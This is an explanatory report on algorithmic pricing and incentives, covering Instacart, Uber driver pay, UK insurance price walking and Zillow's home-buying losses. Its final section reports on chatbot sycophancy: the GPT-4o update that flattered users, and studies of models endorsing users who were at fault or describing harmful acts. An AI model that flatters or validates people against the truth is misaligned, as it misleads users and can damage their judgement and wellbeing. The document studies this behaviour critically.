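Showing shoppers different "original" prices for the same discounted product is harder to defend as price research. All the shoppers at the Seattle store could buy another brand of crackers for $3.99, but Instacart showed them an "original" price of $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. Groundwork Collaborative points out that federal guidance treats a discount from a fictitious original price as deceptive.

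The Federal Trade Commission said it was "disturbed by what we have read in the press", according to SFist's *SF-Based Instacart Dumps Its AI Price-Adjusting Tool* (2025). It questioned Instacart about Eversight, according to Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025). On December 22, less than two weeks after the investigation came out, Instacart ended all item price tests and said they had "missed the mark for some customers". Tests of discounts and promotions continued, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

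### Uber's variable fares and pay

When Uber started in Britain, fares depended on the distance and duration of the trip. Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%, so drivers earned more when passengers paid more. In February 2023 Uber began to replace this system, first in London. It now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors it does not disclose. Uber calls this dynamic pricing, but it does more than adjust prices to demand, because a fare can rise without the driver getting any of the increase.

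Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, working with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that represents gig workers. Through it, 258 drivers used data protection law to obtain their records from Uber, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The hourly figures below are adjusted for inflation and do not subtract fuel, insurance or other costs.

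| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Most of the fall in hourly pay came from time spent waiting for trips. In most months since 2023, Uber drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Uber does not pay for waiting time, so it can put more drivers on the road at little cost to itself, while the drivers lose income and burn fuel.

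Uber's average share of a fare stayed at 25%, which supports the company's statement that its share has been stable. But this average counts every trip equally, so it can stay the same while Uber keeps more of the total money. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 under the old system. In the drivers' records, Uber took larger shares of higher fares. On some trips it kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

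Binns and colleagues calculate that Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving in the two years to February 2022 and £11.70 after the change, a rise of 38%. They do not say they adjusted for inflation, which was high in those years and probably explains a good part of the increase.

### Why the same work pays different amounts

A driver's hourly earnings depend on the pay for each trip, which trips the app offers and how long the driver waits between them. Suppose two drivers each do half-hour trips that pay £12, but one waits 10 minutes for each trip and the other waits 20. The first earns £18 an hour and the second earns £14.40, although Uber pays them the same for every trip.

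Among 114 drivers with records covering both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and Binns and colleagues found no clear difference between them in experience or hours worked. The drivers whose hourly earnings rose had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, which is the opposite of what one would expect if Uber simply paid less to those most willing to work. But accepting more trips also reduces waiting, so this difference does not settle whether Uber pays those drivers less.

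The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that companies pay workers differently according to what they know about them. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on things like location, behaviour and demand. The definition also covers decisions about who gets which job. Dubal drew on hundreds of interviews with gig workers, according to CBS News, and some ride-hail drivers told her that the companies were manipulating them and making them gamble to earn a living.

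Dubal objects partly to low pay and partly to pay that workers cannot check. She cites a 1909 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas law that required mining companies to weigh coal before screening it, so that miners were paid for all the coal they had dug. Even judges of that era, who struck down minimum wages, thought that employers should calculate pay honestly. Dubal wants a ban on algorithmic wage discrimination, with no option for workers to waive it.

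Interviews can show how drivers experience the system, but not what the algorithm does. Two brothers tested it more directly by opening their Uber apps in the same room. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that the app offered one brother slightly more for nearly identical jobs, but the brothers could only guess why.

Lyft called Dubal's paper biased. Uber denies that it personalises pay to individual drivers, and says it does not use their ethnicity, acceptance rate or trip history to set rates, according to Carscoops' *Same Ride, Different Pay*. But in February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was targeting different trips to different drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Both statements could be true if Uber personalises which trips it offers each driver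 but not what those trips pay. Drivers' hourly earnings would still differ, and Dubal would still call that wage discrimination.

Kala (2026), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, compares places in the United States that Uber moved to algorithmic pay at different times. This separates the effect of the new system from general trends better than a before-and-after comparison can. She finds that algorithmic pay lowered average earnings per trip and made pay more personalised, but also made the market more efficient.

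### What drivers can foresee

Uber shows drivers what a trip will pay before they accept it, but they have to guess how much they will earn if they go out on a Friday evening or wait near the airport. To test how much experience still helped, Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and used them to predict pay in later years. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

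Models trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. Models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on those from 2023, the year of the change, and models trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on those from 2024. The new system therefore seems to have replaced the old patterns with new ones, which drivers could learn over time. But the break is less clear than the researchers suggest, since models trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on those from 2023 and 0.83 on those from 2024.

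Drivers have far less data than these models, which pooled everyone's trips. They also can't see what a passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking. Uber has the fare, the pay and the location of every driver, so drivers bear almost all of the uncertainty.

Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" in the Oxford study, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It pointed out that drivers get a weekly breakdown of what they and the company received, and that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in three months. Both points are consistent with a fall in hourly pay.

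Drivers who volunteered their records for the study may have been unhappier with Uber than most, and the researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of the new pricing. Some drivers blamed their longer waits on a recruitment drive, which would have reduced hourly pay under the old system too.

### The British ban on charging loyal customers more

British insurers offer the best evidence on whether a rule can stop this kind of pricing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, found that many offered cheap first-year policies and then raised the price at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. Most firms estimated how likely each customer was to switch and took this into account when setting a price. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020) gives average prices for customers with a typical risk:

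| Insurance | New customer | With the insurer for over 5 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 | 146% |

Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. They were less likely to understand insurance or to know that renewing affected the price. The pricing was clearly biased in the insurers' favor, because they charged more to people who were no more likely to claim but were less likely to leave. Insurers also had to keep spending money to win back the customers who did switch.

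Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a customer renewing home or motor insurance more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. They can still make the same predictions about customers and charge more for a higher risk.

*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), written for the FCA, found that the average renewing home insurance customer paid £95 more than the average new one before the ban and £49 more afterwards. The gap narrowed because new customers' average price rose from £177 to £222, while renewing customers went on paying about £272. High inflation meant that £272 was worth less by the end of the period, but people who used to switch every year lost some of their bargains.

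New motor insurance customers paid £21 more than renewing ones before the ban and £109 more after it. The wider gap is a good sign because long-standing customers are safer drivers on average and had been overpaying for their risk.

To separate the ban's effect from inflation, the researchers compared groups of policies where insurers had practised price walking with groups where they had not. They estimate that the ban lowered the average motor premium by £6.63, or just over 1%. That would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. The regulator had predicted savings of £4.2 billion across both markets.

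The ban therefore reduced the penalty for loyalty much more than it lowered insurance prices overall. Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the gains went to vulnerable people who had struggled to shop around or to wealthy people who had not bothered. Profit margins still rise somewhat the longer a customer stays. The FCA investigated firms with this pattern and generally found either technical errors or legitimate reasons, for example that customers who care less about price are more likely to renew.

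### Disclosure rules and proposed bans in the United States

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to hand over information about surveillance pricing. Its staff's first findings, published in January 2025, covered firms that sell pricing tools and advice to at least 250 businesses. The tools could use details as fine as a shopper's mouse movements or the items they leave unbought in an online basket. The staff used hypothetical examples, so the findings show what the tools can do but not how they affect what customers pay. The Trump administration then shelved the study, according to Groundwork Collaborative.

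New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires many businesses that personalise prices to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Businesses do not have to disclose which data they used or whether the data raised or lowered the price, so Ana and Ben would see the same warning. Shoppers in a purely random price test would see no warning, because the test uses no personal data.

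Attempts at an outright ban made less progress in 2025. A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress that July would prohibit automated systems from using personal data to set individual prices or wages, with exceptions for loyalty schemes and broad discounts, and would let people sue. The sponsors of a similar bill in Colorado withdrew it after industry opposition. California legislators narrowed a general ban so that it would only stop grocery stores from using personal information to raise prices, and would still allow personalized discounts. The bill's sponsor then put it off until 2026.

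Colorado has passed a law that requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. A driver can use this information to work out Uber's share of the fare, but not to find out whether the app would have offered another driver a better trip.

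## Zillow's home-buying algorithm

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. When it began buying homes, it knew less about them than the sellers did, because owners know things about their homes that no database records, whereas Uber knows more about each trip than its drivers do. Zillow relied on its own price forecasts and, unlike Uber, was the main loser from its own algorithm. In November 2021, after three and a half years, it closed the business with thousands of homes worth less than it had paid.

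### From estimating prices to paying them

Since 2006 Zillow has published the "Zestimate", an automated estimate of a home's value. The company earned most of its money by selling adverts and customer leads to estate agents, but by 2018 that business was growing more slowly. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. Companies that do this are known as iBuyers, short for instant buyers. Two other iBuyers, Opendoor and Offerpad, had started in 2014 and 2015.

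Much of what is known about how the business worked internally comes from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which investors filed after the business failed. Their lawyers drew on accounts from five former employees and on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider. No court has tested the allegations at trial.

According to the complaint, Zillow worked out an offer in stages:

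1. The Zestimate usually gave a starting figure. From February 2021 it also served as the opening cash offer on some homes, about 900,000 of them by June.
2. Pricing analysts adjusted the figure for the individual home.
3. Models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.
4. Zillow offered the owner the price at which it expected to resell.
5. If the owner was interested, a team inspected the home, and Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs from its final offer.

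Zillow planned to pay close to what it expected to resell a home for, so it had to earn money in other ways. It charged sellers a fee, much like an agent's commission, and hoped to sell mortgages and other services to buyers and sellers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow intended to make no more than 2% on the resale itself, so that owners would not feel cheated. That is $8,000 on a $400,000 home, which leaves little room for forecasting errors.

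These small margins were attractive only if Zillow bought many homes. In February 2019, its co-founder Rich Barton returned as chief executive and set a target of 5,000 homes a month and $20 billion of revenue within five years. The whole company's revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion. Barton expected the cost per home to fall as the business grew, and thought the market might be "winner take most".

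### Why a forecast that is right on average can lose money

Homeowners decided which of Zillow's offers to accept. This can lead to adverse selection, in which the better-informed side of a deal accepts mainly the offers that are bad for the other side.

Suppose Zillow makes offers on 300 homes, each of which will resell for $400,000. Its forecasts are $20,000 too low for 100 homes, correct for 100 and $20,000 too high for 100, so they are right on average. Owners have a fair idea of what they could get elsewhere, so they accept 10% of the low offers, 30% of the accurate ones and 60% of the high ones.

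| Offer | Offers made | Homes bought | Profit or loss on resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 100 | 10 | +$200,000 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 30 | $0 |
| $420,000 | 100 | 60 | −$1,200,000 |
| All | 300 | 100 | −$1,000,000 |

Zillow overpays by an average of $10,000 on the homes it gets, which more than wipes out the $8,000 it hoped to make. In general:

Average overpayment = average error + Cov(error, chance of acceptance) / average chance of acceptance

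The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly acceptance rises with the size of the error. In the example, the average error is zero, the covariance is $3,333, and the average chance of acceptance is one third, which gives $10,000. More accurate forecasts reduce the loss, but an unbiased forecast alone does not remove it.

Competition makes this worse, because an owner with offers from Zillow, Opendoor and Offerpad will tend to sell to whichever company has overestimated the home's value the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the predicted profit. A buyer can protect itself by lowering every bid, but it will then buy fewer homes.

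Zillow checked the accuracy of its offers against the prices owners got when they refused an offer and sold the traditional way. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said those prices were within 1% of Zillow's offers. But this check leaves out every home that Zillow bought. In the example, the 200 refused offers were $5,000 too low on average, while the accepted ones were $10,000 too high. A company that looked only at the refusals would conclude that it should offer more.

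### A market that speeds up, then slows

Zillow also had to forecast resale prices, and forecasts based on past sales tend to lag behind the market. If price growth is accelerating, the offers come in too low and most owners refuse, so the company buys few homes and makes a good profit on each. If price growth then slows, the same lag makes the offers too high and many owners accept, so the company buys the most homes when it is overpaying for them.

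Zillow had told investors that its return per home should stay within 2% of breaking even while it expanded. Rising home prices helped push the return, before interest, to 6.7% in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5% in the first quarter of 2021. But Zillow bought only 1,856 homes that quarter, far fewer than it had planned and fewer than Opendoor. According to the Wall Street Journal, a senior vice president told a meeting, "This is code red." A former data scientist recalled that the company thought it was making too much money on each home and gaining too little market share.

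### Project Ketchup

Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's system began adding as much as 7% to the prices its analysts suggested. The former data scientist said the combined add-ons averaged 7% to 8% between May and July 2021. A former pricing analyst remembered valuing a home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000, which analysts could not change. The analyst said the add-ons applied to about 10% of offers at first and to 90% by September.

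The effect of such an add-on depends on how home prices change afterward. Suppose Zillow adds $20,000 to every offer in the example, and owners accept 80% of the new top offers of $440,000. The table shows the total profit or loss on resale, before fees and costs.

| | Homes bought | Prices rise 5% | Prices stay flat | Prices fall 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers at the forecast | 100 | +$1.0 million | −$1.0 million | −$3.0 million |
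| Offers $20,000 higher | 170 | −$1.0 million | −$4.4 million | −$7.8 million |

The add-on increases home purchases by 70%, but if prices stay flat, it more than quadruples the loss. Zillow's actual purchases rose much faster, to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

According to Business Insider, the company also made its offers more attractive by deducting less for repairs, which left less money to pay contractors. Many turned the work down, and unrepaired homes piled up. Each one cost about $225 a day to hold, so an extra 36 days would use up the $8,000 margin on a $400,000 home.

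Staff who complained about the prices were told that the model was working as intended. That reply may have been sincere if the add-ons were an attempt at a better forecast. The former pricing analyst believed that they reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, and said the team insisted they were correct. Zillow Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) likewise describes investors as objecting to manual adjustments meant to keep up with volatile price rises. But another former employee said that regional managers spoke openly of overpaying on purpose, on instructions from the company's leaders.

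Both could be true of different add-ons. The former data scientist said that Zillow did not change the pricing algorithms, so the change was to the decision rule that turned a forecast into an offer. At Zillow, a target changed how the company used its forecasts, whereas at naviHealth, managers reportedly turned forecasts into targets for staff.

### The closure

On October 18, 2021, Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy more homes and blamed a backlog of repairs. On November 2, it announced that it would close Zillow Offers. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

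Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow cut a quarter of its staff, or roughly 1,600 to 2,000 people, based on reported totals of more than 6,400 employees (Michigan Public, 2021) and roughly 8,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes Zillow's second reason for closing the business. The business could make a consistent profit only at a large scale, and reaching that scale would have taken too much capital and made the company's earnings too volatile. A small buyer could absorb a forecasting error that would be dangerous for a company planning to own tens of thousands of homes.

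Owners who sold to Zillow generally did well. One former employee told Bloomberg that people were delighted to get $50,000 more than their home was worth. The decisions were biased against the firm, and shareholders, employees and contractors bore the losses.

### How much was forecasting error

The size of the loss is consistent with the size of the add-ons. The write-down was about $31,400 for each home bought in the third quarter. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overvalued its purchases by around 8%. The former data scientist estimated the add-ons at 7% to 8%. The match is only suggestive, because not every offer included an add-on, and adverse selection and a cooling market could have produced a loss of the same size.

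*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) provides separate evidence of a fault in the Zestimate. It describes a feedback loop in which published estimates influence sale prices, which then train the next version of the model, causing the algorithm to overstate its own accuracy. Using data from Zillow, the paper finds that the Zestimate's stated confidence dropped abruptly in June 2021, when the company released a major update. The algorithm's overconfidence may have encouraged Zillow to use the Zestimate as a cash offer in February 2021. It explains less convincingly the write-down, which concerned homes bought after the update.

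Opendoor and Offerpad used similar methods in the same market, and both kept buying homes after Zillow stopped. It was therefore possible in late 2021 to forecast prices well enough to stay in business, though a company can survive for years while losing money. Comparing what each company lost on homes bought in the same cities in the same months would be more informative.

The evidence on repairs is better. Zillow attributed its repair backlog to shortages of labour and materials, which its rivals faced too. But contractors told Business Insider that Opendoor and Redfin, another iBuyer, often paid more for the same work. One said that Redfin paid $2.25 a foot for painting and Zillow paid $1.35. Zillow was therefore at least partly responsible for the backlog.

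Opendoor also had less reason to rush. It had about three quarters of the iBuyer market in 2017, while Zillow had about a quarter at the end of 2020 and had promised investors enormous growth. That growth target probably turned a manageable forecasting problem into a huge loss. At the start of 2021, Zillow's forecasts were too low, so it missed purchases but didn't lose money. Without the target, it could have kept buying fewer homes at a profit while it improved the model. Instead, it corrected the error that was holding back growth just before prices slowed. The data scientist's team tracked progress towards the purchasing goal every day, but the company could not see how much it had lost on a home until weeks or months later.

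Growth was a means to profit, because Barton expected a large company to have lower costs and most of the market. The commercial incentive therefore made the algorithm's decisions less reliable for Zillow.

### The investors' lawsuit

Investors sued Zillow on November 16, 2021. They had to show that the company had misled them about buying homes this way, not that doing so was foolish. In August 2021, Zillow had credited its record purchases to better pricing models and strong demand, without mentioning the add-ons.

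Zillow Group responds in its brief that the models had improved, but not by enough to make the business viable. Wolfe (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action* that Zillow's lawyers also argued it had disclosed the risks of a new venture that "simply did not work out".

In August 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of everyone who lost money on Zillow shares bought between August 5 and November 2, 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) sets out the allegations about Project Ketchup but does not decide whether they are true. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order a year later in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), quoting Zillow's admission that its algorithm's error rate had been "far more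 volatile" than it expected.

The judge set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, and on October 28 the company agreed to pay $212.5 million. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing and that its insurers will cover about $48 million. The investors' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), still has to ask the court for preliminary and then final approval. If the court approves the settlement, no jury will decide whether Zillow's managers knew they were overpaying.

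## Chatbots trained on user approval and paid for by advertising

Developers may not notice a chatbot's bad advice if users enjoy reading it, because they judge their products partly by whether people like the answers and come back. Zillow's overpayments, by contrast, eventually showed up in its accounts. Training on user approval can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when they are wrong. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 2026, which gives it another reason to keep people talking to the chatbot.

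### How ratings become a reward

A language model first learns to predict text and then trains on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it combines many signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves.

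Developers often collect ratings by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then fit a reward r to the choices:

Chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The flattering answer's reward is then 0.405 higher. Training typically maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of the flattering answer are multiplied by e^(0.405/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 57, so a model that gave the two answers equally often before training gives the flattering one 98% of the time afterwards.

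User approval is a poor proxy for helpfulness when users cannot judge the answer themselves. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound will notice encouragement immediately but may not discover for a year that the plan was bad.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The changes included fresher data, a different use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

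OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user wants to quit a steady job to open a café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two changes then each raise approval's share of the reward by ten percentage points.

| Approval's share of the reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
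|---|---|---|
| 15% (before the update) | 0.755 | 0.645 |
| 25% (either change alone) | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 35% (both changes) | 0.695 | 0.705 |

A company that tested the changes separately would see the candid answer win both times.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

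OpenAI's automated test results were generally good, but none of its pre-release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a rival developer, had created a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than its own testers' unease and completed the release on April 25.

Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

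In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On May 2 it described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

### How much the usage figures counted

OpenAI wrote that it released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It says its A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings and side-by-side preferences. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return daily with HH, a measure that had by then become important to the ChatGPT team. A spokesperson said the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

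There is therefore direct evidence that usage figures favoured HH and that managers trusted the test results over the testers' doubts. Their financial motive is an inference, though a reasonable one, because OpenAI needed more paying users to justify its valuation. A charity that treated return visits as a sign of usefulness could have made the same mistake, because people can use a product more without being better off, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of social media.

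The choice of replacement is harder to explain as an oversight. OpenAI described the restored version, called GG internally, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG despite some known flattery because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

HH was the default for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of the serious harm attributed to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have become ill without using ChatGPT. A joint study by OpenAI and the MIT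 Media Lab found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, but people who are already struggling may use chatbots more.

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The message is direct evidence of commercial pressure, but not of a decision to make the model more flattering. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests from users attached to it. About 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users, were still using it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

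### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. It reports that the models did so 49% more often than humans, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. When asked for general advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher.

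The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47%. The figures for general advice and harmful acts include only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, and most answers did neither.

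The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those it endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

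Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, despite the harm it causes, because it brings users back.

However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they show that people prefer approval to disapproval but not whether they prefer flattery to balanced advice. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, so the disapproving chatbot could have distorted their judgement too. The researchers acknowledge the missing baseline and say that users often took neutral replies as approval.

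### Whether users want still more of it

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who consulted a chatbot with people who had no AI advice. Their 1,500 participants each said which way they were leaning on ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, before making them. About 62% of the arguments an ordinary chatbot gave them supported that leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because it also gave them useful facts and some opposing arguments. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic had almost no effect on the gap between them.

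Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This weakens the claim that users reward ever more flattery. It does not contradict the experiments on conflicts, because these decisions were less personal than a quarrel with a friend.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how often it stayed accurate when a simulated user kept pressing for another answer. Accuracy was 82% with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instructions and 9% with instructions to be strongly sycophantic. They also had about 400 people use these versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. These users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but did not rate the sycophantic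 version any higher than the ordinary one.

A company therefore seems to gain little by adding flattery to a current model, but may lose approval by removing what is already there. The models on the market are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not trended upward since 2024.

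### How the models of 2026 score

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models on ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng, Yu and colleagues. ELEPHANT uses posts from the same Reddit forum and checks whether a model validates a writer who was at fault, softens its criticism or accepts the writer's framing. It also checks whether the model tells both sides of a conflict that they are right. Researchers usually test models through the interface for software developers, but Klem and Peters also used the websites the public uses. The table shows the share of results they classed as sycophantic.

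| Model | Public website | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

For three of the four chatbots, the public version was more sycophantic than the one researchers usually test. Companies may give the chatbots on their websites extra instructions that make them warmer, but the study could not identify the cause. The scores count tactful criticism as sycophancy, so they probably overstate the harm.

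Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports much lower figures for ordinary use in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. These conversations were not selected because the user was at fault, and another Claude model graded them, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

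Anthropic then trained newer Claude models on invented relationship problems in which users push back against Claude's assessment. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers by Anthropic's written principles rather than by whether users liked them. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training contributed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60 on Anthropic's sycophancy scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5.

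### Adverts beside the answers

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT, a plan it had announced in January. The adverts appeared below answers for logged-in adults in the United States on the free version or the cheapest subscription, Go. OpenAI matched adverts to the conversation and the user's past interactions with adverts, according to AI News' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. Someone looking up recipes might see an advert for meal kits.

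OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that the company always labels them clearly. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reported a similar pledge from Altman not to accept money to influence answers. OpenAI says the revenue helps pay for free and cheap access. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog Pixel Envy, questioned whether the ads looked as separate from the answers as OpenAI claimed. Anthropic kept Claude free of ads, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*.

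Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, adverts can make long conversations more profitable. Suppose each reply costs the company 0.3 cents. If a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, 1,000 extra replies cost the company $3 and bring in nothing directly. If each reply also earns 0.5 cents from adverts, the same 1,000 replies make a profit of $2. The company then has more reason to choose whichever version of the chatbot keeps people talking, even if no advertiser pays for a particular answer. This is an inference from how the company earns money, not evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed.

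Outsiders could test the promise because OpenAI lets free users turn adverts off in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without adverts and compare how often the answers recommend products from companies that advertise. A difference would suggest that adverts were affecting the answers, but the test would miss a bias built into the model for all users.

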